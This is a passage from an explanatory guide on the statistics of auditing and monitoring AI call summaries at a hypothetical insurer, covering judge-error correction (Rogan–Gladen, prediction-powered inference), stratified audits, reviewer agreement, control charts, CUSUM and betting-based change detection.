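An automatic checker misses some defective summaries and flags some sound ones, so the share it flags is not the defect rate. Suppose the insurer's checker flags 80% of defective summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). These figures, like all the insurer's numbers here, are invented.

| | Ordinary week | Storm week with new policy wording |
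|---|---|---|
| Defective summaries | 350 of 10,000 (3.5%) | 1,840 of 20,000 (9.2%) |
| Defective and flagged | 280 | 1,472 |
| Sound but flagged | 483 | 908 |
| All flagged | 763 (7.6%) | 2,380 (11.9%) |

In the ordinary week, the flagged share is more than twice the defect rate, and nearly two-thirds of the flags are false. In the storm week, the defect rate is 2.6 times as high as in the ordinary week, but the flagged share is only 1.6 times as high.

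### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the insurer knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged share. Flags come from defective summaries that the checker catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × defect rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − defect rate)

Solving for the defect rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

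defect rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated defect rate is (7.625% − 5%) ÷ 75% = 3.5% for the ordinary week and (11.9% − 5%) ÷ 75% = 9.2% for the storm week. Both estimates match the true rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language-model judges. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models tested, and the correction reduced the bias for each.

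The correction needs enough human verdicts to measure sensitivity and specificity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The insurer's estimate would also be negative in any week when the checker flagged fewer than 5% of summaries. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. False alarms alone could explain the flags in these cases, so a zero produced this way is poor evidence that no summaries are defective.

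### When the checker drifts

The insurer measures sensitivity and specificity once and then applies them to later weeks. If either has changed since, the corrected rate will be wrong.

| Change in the checker | True defect rate | Flagged share | Corrected with the old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Specificity falls to 90% | 3.5% | 12.45% | 9.9% |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

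In the second row, the insurer sees a crisis that has not happened. In the third, most of a real one disappears.

A supplier's update could cause either change, but so could a storm that degrades phone lines, even if the checker's model and prompt stay the same. Sensitivity can fall because the checker reads transcripts and so misses defects caused by transcription errors. In the earlier example, 70 of the 350 defective summaries were defective only because of such errors, so a checker that found every other defect would have a sensitivity of 80%. If bad lines doubled those 70 defective summaries to 140, the checker would find 280 of 420, or 67%.

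Storm callers also describe several problems at once and correct themselves later, which may make errors harder to find. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the checker for a chat program that takes food and drink orders. They judged it better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that require comparing several turns, such as a wrong shopping basket. They drew this from representative examples and did not measure a rate for each kind. The checker's official verdict caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. The judge model had noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes did not count towards the verdict, which depended only on crashes and fixed tests. The low catch rate is therefore mainly a reason to test the whole checker, including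 what happens to the judge model's output.

Specificity can fall too, because the checker flags a summary when the handler has corrected a transcription error such as "fifty tiles". When a storm causes more transcription errors, careful handlers will trigger false flags more often.

Overall specificity can fall even when specificity for each type of call stays the same. Suppose it is 95.5% for routine calls and ordinary claims but 85% for storm claims. In an ordinary week this averages 95%, because storm claims are rare. In a storm week with the old policy wording, it averages about 91.5%. The checker then flags 13.3% of summaries, and correcting with the old 95% gives a defect rate of 11.1%, although the true rate is 6.8%. The insurer can avoid this error by measuring sensitivity and specificity for each type of call and correcting each type separately.

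Raw flags would also mislead a manager who compared call types. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ludwig and colleagues showing that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a comparison if its errors depend on what is being compared. Here, storm claims would look worse than they are, partly because the checker wrongly flags them more often.

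### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It does not require the insurer to know the checker's sensitivity or specificity. The checker assesses every summary, and people check a random audit sample against the recordings. Counting a defective verdict as 1 and a sound verdict as 0, the estimate is:

defect rate = checker's average over all calls + average of (human verdict − checker's verdict) in the audit sample

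Suppose the insurer audits 200 calls from the ordinary week, and reviewers find nine defective summaries. The checker flagged seven of these, missed two, and also flagged 11 sound summaries. The two misses count as +1 each and the 11 false flags as −1 each, so the average difference is −9/200, or −4.5 percentage points. The checker flagged 7.6% of all calls, so the estimate is 7.6% − 4.5% = 3.1%. The audit sample alone would give 9/200, or 4.5%.

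The formula is right on average, no matter how poor the checker is. If the checker flags too many summaries, the average difference is negative by the same amount, which cancels the error. Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, from work published in 1976.

The method requires the insurer to choose the audit sample at random from the calls it wants to describe, and to run the same version of the checker on all those calls. The sample must exclude calls that the insurer used to write or adjust the checker's prompt, because the checker may do unusually well on them. The reviewers must also use the recordings, not just the transcripts.

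### How much the checker helps

Correcting the average doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. With a true defect rate of 3.5%, the reviewers and the checker disagree on about 5.5% of calls, mostly because of false flags. Prediction-powered inference uses the audit sample to estimate how often they disagree. Because disagreements are more common than defects, its estimate is less precise than one based on the audit sample alone.

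A tuned version called PPI++ gives the checker less weight:

defect rate = defect rate in the audit sample + λ × (flagged share of all calls − flagged share of the audit sample)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses the audit sample alone, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. For this checker in an ordinary week, the best value is about 0.35. The checker flagged 9.0% of the audit sample but only 7.6% of all calls, so the sample probably had a slightly higher defect rate than calls overall. The tuned estimate is therefore lower than the audit's 4.5%, at 4.5% + 0.35 × (7.6% − 9.0%) = 4.0%.

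The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error for 200 audited calls, calculated with variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The Rogan–Gladen row applies if the insurer measures sensitivity and specificity on the same 200 calls.

| Method | True rate 3.5%, 10,000 calls | True rate 9.2%, 20,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample alone | ±2.5 points | ±4.0 points |
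| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points | ±3.5 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±2.2 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.2 points | ±4.5 points |

These margins are rough, especially in the first column, because 200 ordinary calls contain only about seven defective summaries. Using the checker without tuning makes the estimate less precise in the ordinary week and more precise in the storm week, when defects are more common. The tuned version is the most precise in both weeks, but the gain is modest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. In the ordinary week, that correlation is about 0.52, so the saving is about 27%, and an audit of 200 calls with the checker is about as precise as one of 270 without it.

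At 20 minutes per call, 200 audits take about 67 hours. A margin of ±1 point would take about 1,300 audits without the checker and 980 with it. The checker therefore saves more than 100 hours of listening, but a precise weekly estimate still takes far more human work than most insurers would expect.

The methods rank similarly on real data. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models and treated a random tenth of the votes as the human sample. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost useless for a rate between 0% and 100%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human votes alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier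 benchmark.

The tuned method can also fail when the audit is small, because the insurer has to estimate λ from the same few calls. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for bell-shaped data, the method beats the human sample alone only if the correlation between human and automatic scores exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This formula assumes that the labels are split, with one half used to set λ for the other. The threshold is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 200. The insurer's correlation of 0.52 exceeds both, but the formula is only a guide because rare defects don't follow a bell curve. Without the split, the intervals tend to be too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

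### Which changes each method can handle

The two corrections depend on different things staying the same. Rogan–Gladen still works when the defect rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it because an organisation can therefore collect human labels once and reuse them. Prediction-powered inference does not allow this reuse. Suppose the insurer measures an average difference of −4.1 points in an ordinary week and reuses it in the storm week with the new wording. The estimate would be 11.9% − 4.1% = 7.8%, although the true rate is 9.2%.

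With a new random audit each week, prediction-powered inference accounts for changes in both the defect rate and the checker. If specificity falls to 90%, the audit contains more false flags, and the average difference becomes correspondingly more negative. The method is therefore the safer choice for an insurer that can audit regularly.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same sensitivity and specificity for different models can reverse a comparison. The test compared two small language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both models' results with the same figures made it look 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, so the shared figures were wrong for at least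 one model. The tuned method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points.

The size of such errors depends on sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. At the insurer, the denominator is 0.75, so each percentage point of unexplained flags adds 1.3 points to the estimated defect rate. If it were 0.3, each would add 3.3 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator with every corrected result. An insurer comparing an old call summariser with a new one also needs to audit summaries from both, because the checker may be more accurate on one than the other.

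### Sampling by type of call

A random audit of 200 calls in an ordinary week will include only about ten storm claims. To learn more about them, the insurer can choose a set number of calls at random from each type and then weight the results. Suppose its reviewers find the following:

| Type of call | Calls in the week | Calls audited | Defective | Calls that each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
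| Routine | 7,000 | 80 | 2 | 87.5 |
| Ordinary claim | 2,500 | 60 | 3 | 41.7 |
| Storm claim | 500 | 60 | 7 | 8.3 |

The simple average is 12/200, or 6%, which is too high because storm claims make up 30% of the audit but only 5% of the calls. Weighting each defective summary by the number of calls it represents gives 2 × 87.5 + 3 × 41.7 + 7 × 8.3 ≈ 358 defective summaries, or 3.6%.

This design cuts the margin of error for storm claims from about ±20 points with ten audits to about ±8 with 60, while the margin for the overall rate rises only slightly, from ±2.5 to ±2.7. Separate estimates also make problems in a single topic easier to see. In simulations for *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while a monitor that kept them separate detected it with the same amount of checking.

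The weights have to come from the week the insurer is measuring. In a storm week, storm claims are 40% of calls, so using the ordinary week's weights would hide most of the increase in defects.

Weighting also works with prediction-powered inference. The insurer multiplies each difference between the human's and the checker's verdicts by the number of calls that the audited call represents, then adds the results to the checker's total for all calls. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) sets out the same calculation for national statistics offices, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies it to opinion surveys.

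### Summaries chosen because the checker flagged them

Reviewers will naturally look at flagged summaries first, since those are the most likely to need correction. In the ordinary week, 37% of flagged summaries are defective, compared with 0.8% of those that passed. If reviewers checked 200 flagged summaries and 200 random ones and averaged the results, they would overestimate the defect rate, putting it at about 20%.

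The checker's sensitivity also cannot be estimated from flagged summaries alone. The checker caught every defective summary among them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

The insurer can still use flags to plan an audit if it also checks summaries that passed. It could audit 100 random summaries from each group and weight the results by the groups' sizes: 7.6% × 37% + 92.4% × 0.8% ≈ 3.5%. The margin of error is about ±1.7 points, compared with ±2.5 for 200 summaries chosen without regard to flags. However, nearly half the time, the sample of 100 passed summaries will contain no defective ones, and the checker will seem to miss nothing. The insurer should therefore audit more passed summaries than flagged ones, or combine several weeks of audits.

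Summaries that reach reviewers through complaints or staff reports can help the insurer understand errors, but they do not belong in the calculation of the defect rate. Nobody knows how likely each one was to be chosen, so weighting cannot correct for the way they were selected.

### When reviewers disagree

Both corrections rely on the human verdict being correct. Lee and colleagues state this, assuming that reviewers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. But reviewers mishear recordings, overlook omissions and disagree about which errors are serious. In one batch of the food-ordering conversations, Zhang and colleagues' review process raised 147 suspected problems, but only 85 remained after a second check that tried to refute them.

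Reviewers' mistakes matter more when defects are rare. Suppose 3.5% of summaries are defective, and each reviewer misses 10% of the defective summaries and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. The audit would then record 0.9 × 3.5% + 0.02 × 96.5% = 5.1% as defective, nearly 1.5 times the true rate. A larger audit would only estimate this wrong figure more precisely, and prediction-powered inference would estimate the same 5.1%.

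Percentage agreement would hide the problem, as it can with checkers. If two such reviewers make mistakes independently, they will agree on about 96% of summaries. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two reviewers who each rejected 5.1% of summaries at random would agree on about 90% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.956 − 0.904) ÷ (1 − 0.904), or about 0.54, where 1 is full agreement.

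Having two reviewers check every audited summary separately, with a third settling any disagreement, can remove much of the error. The recorded rate falls from 5.1% to about 3.5%. The work roughly doubles, since the third reviewer is needed for only about 4% of summaries. The improvement depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If the rules are unclear on whether "Joan Hale moved out because of the damp" is an acceptable inference, all three may make the same mistake, and the insurer needs a clearer rule instead of more reviewers.

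Reviewers should not see the checker's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it. The same bias at the insurer would make the checker look more accurate than it is, so both corrections would remove too little of its error.

### Rescoring a reference set

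Weekly audits can take a long time to reveal a change in the checker because each contains so few defective summaries. The insurer can detect a change sooner by regularly running the current checker on a reference set of stored summaries that people have already judged. The insurer needs to reuse those summaries rather than generate new ones, so that only a change in the checker can change the result.

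A set with 200 defective and 200 sound summaries would work well. The checker should flag about 160 of the defective ones and 10 of the sound ones. If sensitivity fell to 50%, it would flag only 100 of the defective ones, and if specificity fell to 90%, it would flag 20 of the sound ones. The defective summaries should come from random audits or full reviews where possible, because if the insurer collected them from the checker's flags, the set would contain only errors that the checker can already find.

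Li tested this approach on two collections with human ratings, one of AI assistants' answers and one of summaries. In each simulated run, the judge scored a stream of 1,200 items and rescored one of 200 reference items after every fifth item. Partway through, Li replaced the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, with a newer version that gave slightly higher scores. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. With only 50 reference items and one rescored after every twentieth item, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs for each collection.

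Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores enough to make the products seem worse. At the setting that waits longest before attributing lower scores to the product, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with assistants' answers and in all 120 with summaries. Some of these runs also included a real decline in the product. In those runs, the method reports only the judge's change, because the judge's evidence about the product is unreliable until someone has dealt with that change.

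When the reference set shows that the checker has changed, the insurer should stop using the old sensitivity and specificity. Xie similarly notes that old guarantees for deployed language models in general may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a change. The insurer may not need new human verdicts to update its figures. As Fiedler notes, it can run the new checker on the summaries that people have already judged and recalculate both figures from the results.

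A stable result on the reference set does not show that the checker still works on current calls. If the set consists of calls from a quiet spring, the checker could score the same as before on it while missing half the defective summaries of storm claims. The insurer can add storm calls from earlier years, but new policy wording or a damaged phone network may still cause errors that do not appear in those calls. During a storm, the insurer also needs to audit a random sample of that week's storm claims.

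## Detecting a change over time and finding its cause

Even when the defect rate stays at 3.5%, the number of defective summaries in a random audit of 200 varies around an average of seven. Hale's insurer therefore needs an alarm rule, which sets in advance how far the results can depart from the baseline before someone investigates. Xie gives the general form of such a rule:

alarm time = the first t at which W_t > b

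W_t is a figure calculated from all the results up to time t, and b is the limit.

Two averages describe how well a rule works: the time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, measure this delay for the least favourable run of results before the change, because a long series of good results can slow some rules down.

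The table gives both averages for three possible limits on the insurer's weekly audit. These figures and the other weekly chances below for audits of 200 and 80 calls come from exact binomial calculations unless marked as approximate.

| Alarm if the audit finds | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if the defect rate doubles to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more defective summaries | 20 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
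| 15 or more | 205 weeks (about 4 years) | 2.3 weeks |
| 17 or more | 1,340 weeks (about 26 years) | 4.2 weeks |

A higher limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay in detecting a real change. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes the same trade-off. The right limit depends on what an alarm leads to. A false alarm every five months is tolerable if it leads only to another hundred audits, but one every four years may be too many if it leads the insurer to withdraw its call summariser.

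### The control chart

A control chart plots the defect rate in each week's audit and adds lines for the limits. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline defect rate and n is the number of audited summaries. For the insurer, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so the upper limit is 7.4%. That is 14.8 defective summaries out of 200, so 15 or more trigger an alarm. The lower limit is below zero, so this chart cannot signal an improvement.

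If the results followed a bell curve, one would exceed the upper limit by chance 0.13% of the time. The true figure here is 0.49%, nearly four times as high, because rare defects have a lopsided distribution. The insurer should therefore calculate this probability directly instead of relying on the usual rule.

The baseline also has to come from enough audits. Suppose the insurer used the 800 audits from its first four weeks and measured 2.9% instead of 3.5%, an ordinary sampling error for that many audits. The limit would drop to 13 defective summaries, and false alarms would come every 40 weeks instead of every 205.

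The next table applies the chart to the storm week. Storm claims make up 40% of that week's calls, so a random audit of 200 calls includes about 80 storm claims, enough to chart separately.

| Audit | True defect rate | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 calls, ordinary week | 3.5% | 15 | 0.5% |
| 200 calls, storm week | 6.8% | 15 | 39% |
| 200 calls, storm week with new policy wording | 9.2% | 15 | 83% |
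| 80 storm claims, old wording | 12% | 19 | 0.3% |
| 80 storm claims, new wording | 18% | 19 | 12% |

The overall chart is good at detecting a bad week but poor at identifying its cause. An alarm is only about twice as likely with the new wording as without it, because the storm's call mix alone raises the defect rate a lot. The chart for storm claims removes the effect of the mix, but it has too few calls to detect the change reliably. It gives no alarm seven times out of eight, even though the new wording causes 480 extra defective summaries of storm claims that week.

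### How many summaries to audit

The insurer can work out in advance how many audits it needs. If p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the rate it wants to detect, the number that gives an 80% chance of an alarm in a single week is roughly:

n = [(3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 3 comes from the chart's limit, and 0.84 is the point on a standard bell curve below which 80% of values fall. At 20 minutes per call, the formula gives the following workloads.

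| Rise to detect within one week | Audits needed | Listening time |
|---|---|---|
| All calls, 3.5% to 9.2% | about 200 | 67 hours |
| All calls, 3.5% to 7% | about 480 | 160 hours |
| All calls, 3.5% to 5% | about 2,400 | 800 hours |
| Storm claims, 12% to 18% | about 470 | 157 hours |

The size of the rise matters most, because detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many audited calls. If the insurer used its whole audit of 200 calls on storm claims, it would still have only about a 38% chance of detecting the effect of the new wording in one week, and it would learn nothing about its other calls.

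### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The control chart treats each week separately. Five weeks in a row with 12 defective summaries each would be very unlikely at a defect rate of 3.5%, but none of them would cross a limit of 15. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control-chart rules, illustrates how a large jump puts one point outside the limits, while a moderate shift appears as a long run of points on one side of the average.

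CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule designed for moderate shifts. It keeps a running total that rises with each defective summary and falls with each sound one. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives this form for results that are either good or bad:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t = log(p₁ ÷ p₀) for a defective summary, and log((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) for a sound one

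Suppose the insurer designs the rule to detect a doubling from 3.5% to 7%. Each defective summary then adds 0.69 to the total and each sound one subtracts 0.037, so about 19 sound summaries cancel one defective one. The total tends to fall when the defect rate is below about 5.1% and rise when it is above. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, explains that the total never goes below zero so that a series of good results cannot offset later bad ones and hide a decline.

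With an alarm threshold of 6, this CUSUM gives about as many false alarms as the control chart. The CUSUM figures in the table are approximate.

| True defect rate | Control chart: average time to an alarm | CUSUM: average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (no change) | 205 weeks | about 225 weeks |
| 5% | 13 weeks | about 8 weeks |
| 7% | 2.3 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| 9.2% | 1.2 weeks | about 1 week |

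CUSUM helps most with small, lasting changes, such as a model update that makes every type of summary slightly worse. It is less useful during a storm, because the storm calls would probably stop before it detected a change. At 80 audits a week, a CUSUM for storm claims designed to detect a rise from 12% to 18% would take about four weeks, compared with eight for the control chart.

The insurer can run a second CUSUM to detect falls in the defect rate. A fall could mean that the summaries have improved or that reviewers have started to miss errors.

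### Why repeated significance tests mislead

A manager might instead run an ordinary significance test every week and investigate whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. For an audit of 200 summaries, this corresponds to a limit of 12 defective ones. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of weekly audits is 93%.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, reduces the false positives caused by repeated testing but doesn't eliminate them. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten such tests during a medical trial raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. In his example, each test needed a threshold of 1.07% to keep the overall chance at 5%. Trial organisers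 can set such a threshold in advance because they plan the number of tests, but a call summariser may run for years with no planned number.

Li compared three methods of detecting change in simulated monitoring of an automatic judge. An ordinary test, rerun on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrived, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs with assistants' answers and 67% of runs with summaries. A method related to CUSUM, with limits tuned on 60 extra runs, reduced false alarms to 8% with answers and 3% with summaries, but it detected a small change in the judge in only 8% of runs with answers and 40% with summaries. A method based on betting kept false alarms to 3% and detected the same change in at least 83% of runs.

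### Monitoring by betting

Betting methods are anytime-valid, which means that their limit on false alarms holds however often someone looks at the results. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the defect rate has risen above 3.5%. After each audited summary, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x − 0.035))

Here x is 1 for a defective summary and 0 for a sound one, and λ sets the size of the bet. When λ is 1.036, a defective summary doubles the gambler's money and a sound one reduces it by 3.6%. If the true defect rate is 3.5% or lower, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the rate has risen above 3.5%.

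A single gambler who starts too early will run out of money, though. In a typical week with seven defective summaries out of 200, the £1 shrinks to about 10p, and after ten such weeks almost nothing remains to bet with when the defect rate finally rises. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every step. One version, based on a classical method called Shiryaev–Roberts, adds £1 before each summary:

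M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × (1 + λ × (x_t − 0.035)), starting from M₀ = 0

If the first two summaries are sound and the third is defective, the total goes from £0.96 to £1.89 to £5.79. While the defect rate stays at 3.5%, the expected total equals the amount put in, so a false alarm at £41,000 takes, on average, at least 41,000 audited summaries, or 205 weeks. In general, a limit of 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α audited summaries before a false alarm.

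CUSUM is closely related. With this value of λ, each bet multiplies the money by a ratio, and CUSUM adds the logarithm of that ratio to its total. CUSUM resets a low total to its starting level, whereas the betting method adds a new stake each time. When both the old and the new rates are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay. Betting is more flexible, because the gambler can change the size of the bet, or what to bet on, before each result.

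Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on basketball scores, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. They looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers from the 2010–11 season onwards, and set the alarm limit to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

### Charts by type of call and by season

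A separate chart for each type of call prevents a change in the mix of calls during a storm from looking like a decline in the summaries. But every chart produces its own false alarms, so three charts that each average one false alarm every 200 weeks will together produce one about every 67 weeks. Each chart also needs enough audits of its own type of call.

Hospitals face a similar problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, a formula converts a patient's risk score into an expected chance of death, which is about 2.5% for a score of 0 and 54% for a score of 50. A risk-adjusted CUSUM then gives each result a weight that depends on that patient's risk. For a summary with an expected defect rate p, and a rule designed to detect a doubling of the odds, the weights are:

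log(2 ÷ (1 + p)) for a defective summary, and log(1 ÷ (1 + p)) for a sound one

| Type of call | Expected defect rate | A defective summary adds | A sound summary subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary claim | 6% | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Storm claim | 12% | 0.58 | 0.11 |

A storm that changes only the mix of calls does not raise this total. But a combined total can hide a problem in one type of call. In the storm week with new wording, the 80 storm claims raise the total by about 0.9 on average, while the other 120 calls lower it by about 1.1. The insurer would need both the combined CUSUM, to detect a general decline, and a separate chart for storm claims.

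Charts of the automatic checker's flags have a different weakness, which is that a change in the mix of calls can set off a false alarm. The checker covers all 10,000 calls in an ordinary week, so three-standard-deviation limits would be only 0.8 percentage points on either side of the usual 7.6%. A week in which storm claims rose from 5% to 20% of calls, and routine calls fell by the same amount, would cross the upper limit. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* warns that very large samples can make limits too narrow in this way. The Laney chart reduces false alarms by widening the limits to reflect how much results normally vary between periods, but the insurer should first remove any variation that it can explain by type of call.

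Some of that variation is seasonal. The insurer should compare January's call mix with earlier Januaries, not with the previous summer, or its monitoring will raise an alarm every winter.

A seasonal baseline for the defect rate is more dangerous because it can treat an uncorrected fault as normal. Suppose the new wording raises the rate for storm claims to 18% in its first winter and nobody corrects the prompt. If the insurer uses that winter as the baseline for the next, the alarm limit for 80 storm claims rises from 19 defective summaries to 25. A further rise to 24% would then trigger an alarm only about 9% of the time, compared with more than half the time under the old limit. A baseline updated every year could also creep upwards without any single rise large enough to notice.

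The insurer can avoid this by letting the expected mix and volume of calls vary with the season while holding constant the acceptable defect rate for each type of call. If bad phone lines make winter summaries worse, the chart should show it, because defects affect customers just as much in winter as at any other time. Any decision to raise the acceptable rate should be made by a named manager and recorded with a reason.

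### A monitor that chooses what to look for

All the rules so far track a measure chosen in advance, which is a problem when nobody knows how the summaries will change. A narrow measure, such as the number of missing dates, will miss an unexpected fault, while a broad one reacts slowly to any particular change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (UCSF and two other universities, October 2026) addresses this trade-off by letting the gambler revise what to bet on.

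At each step, the monitor uses earlier texts to guess when a change occurred and what it was. It then builds a scoring function f that should give high scores to texts from after the change, and applies it to the next text. The return on the bet is:

r_t = f(new text) − average of f over the calibration set

The calibration set is a fixed collection of texts from before monitoring began. To keep the bet fair, the monitor must choose f before processing the new text and without using the calibration set. The total then follows the same Shiryaev–Roberts formula as in the insurer's example, with this return in place of x_t − 0.035.

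The mathematical guarantee on false alarms holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. The team therefore ran simulations with sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000. The average time to a false alarm met its target in every case except a set of 10 with the longest target, 10,000 steps. The team used sets of 30 in its other experiments.

An insurer could not measure its defect rate with a baseline of only 30 summaries. If 3.5% of summaries are defective, a random 30 will contain no defective ones about a third of the time. The estimated baseline rate would then be zero, and the gambler would win on every defective summary and never lose on a sound one. Thirty summaries are enough to establish common features, such as whether summaries usually begin with the customer's name, but measuring the rate of a rare error takes thousands.

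The team compared three kinds of adaptive monitor with fixed ones. The first used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The second reduced those numbers to a few separate features. The third had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed. The fixed monitors measured how far each text was from the typical one, or how closely it matched a description written in advance.

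In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor with yes-or-no questions detected the change faster than any other except one that had been given the exact change, and it usually identified the right question. A fixed monitor with a written description of the change was slow even though the description was correct, because its performance also depended on how well the description matched the actual texts. In tests on photographs of birds, a combination of two adaptive monitors was fastest.

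### An update that mostly helped

The study also tested the monitors on a real change at UCSF, where the supplier of an AI scribe updated its model for the rheumatology department on 25 February 2026. The supplier gave the date and the general aim but no details. The team took 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and examined how doctors edited each draft. The adaptive monitors again detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones. Embeddings worked better than yes-or-no questions this time, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

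The questions were more useful for understanding the change. Over 18 runs, the monitor ended with 72 questions. The language model that had proposed them also sorted them into three groups. The table shows the average share of notes for which the answer was yes.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
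| Missing or corrected clinical information | 21 | 56% | 61% |
| Missing or corrected non-clinical information | 5 | 51% | 67% |

The clearest change was that the drafts contained less clutter for doctors to delete. Many rheumatologists also reported better structure and more precise information about medication. The evidence on clinical content is mixed. Missing or wrong details about treatment fell from 59% of notes to 43% in one example, but corrections to diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59% in another.

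The rise in corrections might mean that the new model made more clinical errors, or that doctors with less clutter to remove had more time to notice errors that had been there before. Edits alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the study did not compare the notes with recordings. The percentages are also unsuitable as error rates, because the monitor selected questions whose answers seemed to have changed, and many of the questions overlap.

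### Alarms for change and alarms for harm

If UCSF had treated the alarm as proof of a fault and returned to the old model, its doctors would have had to delete the clutter again. An alarm for change means only that the texts or the calls are different. Before raising an alarm for harm, the insurer needs evidence that the summaries have become worse, which it gets by auditing them against recordings.

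Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore harmless changes. Their rule calculates a range for the error rate before launch and another for the error rate since, and gives an alarm only when:

lowest plausible current rate > highest plausible baseline rate + tolerance

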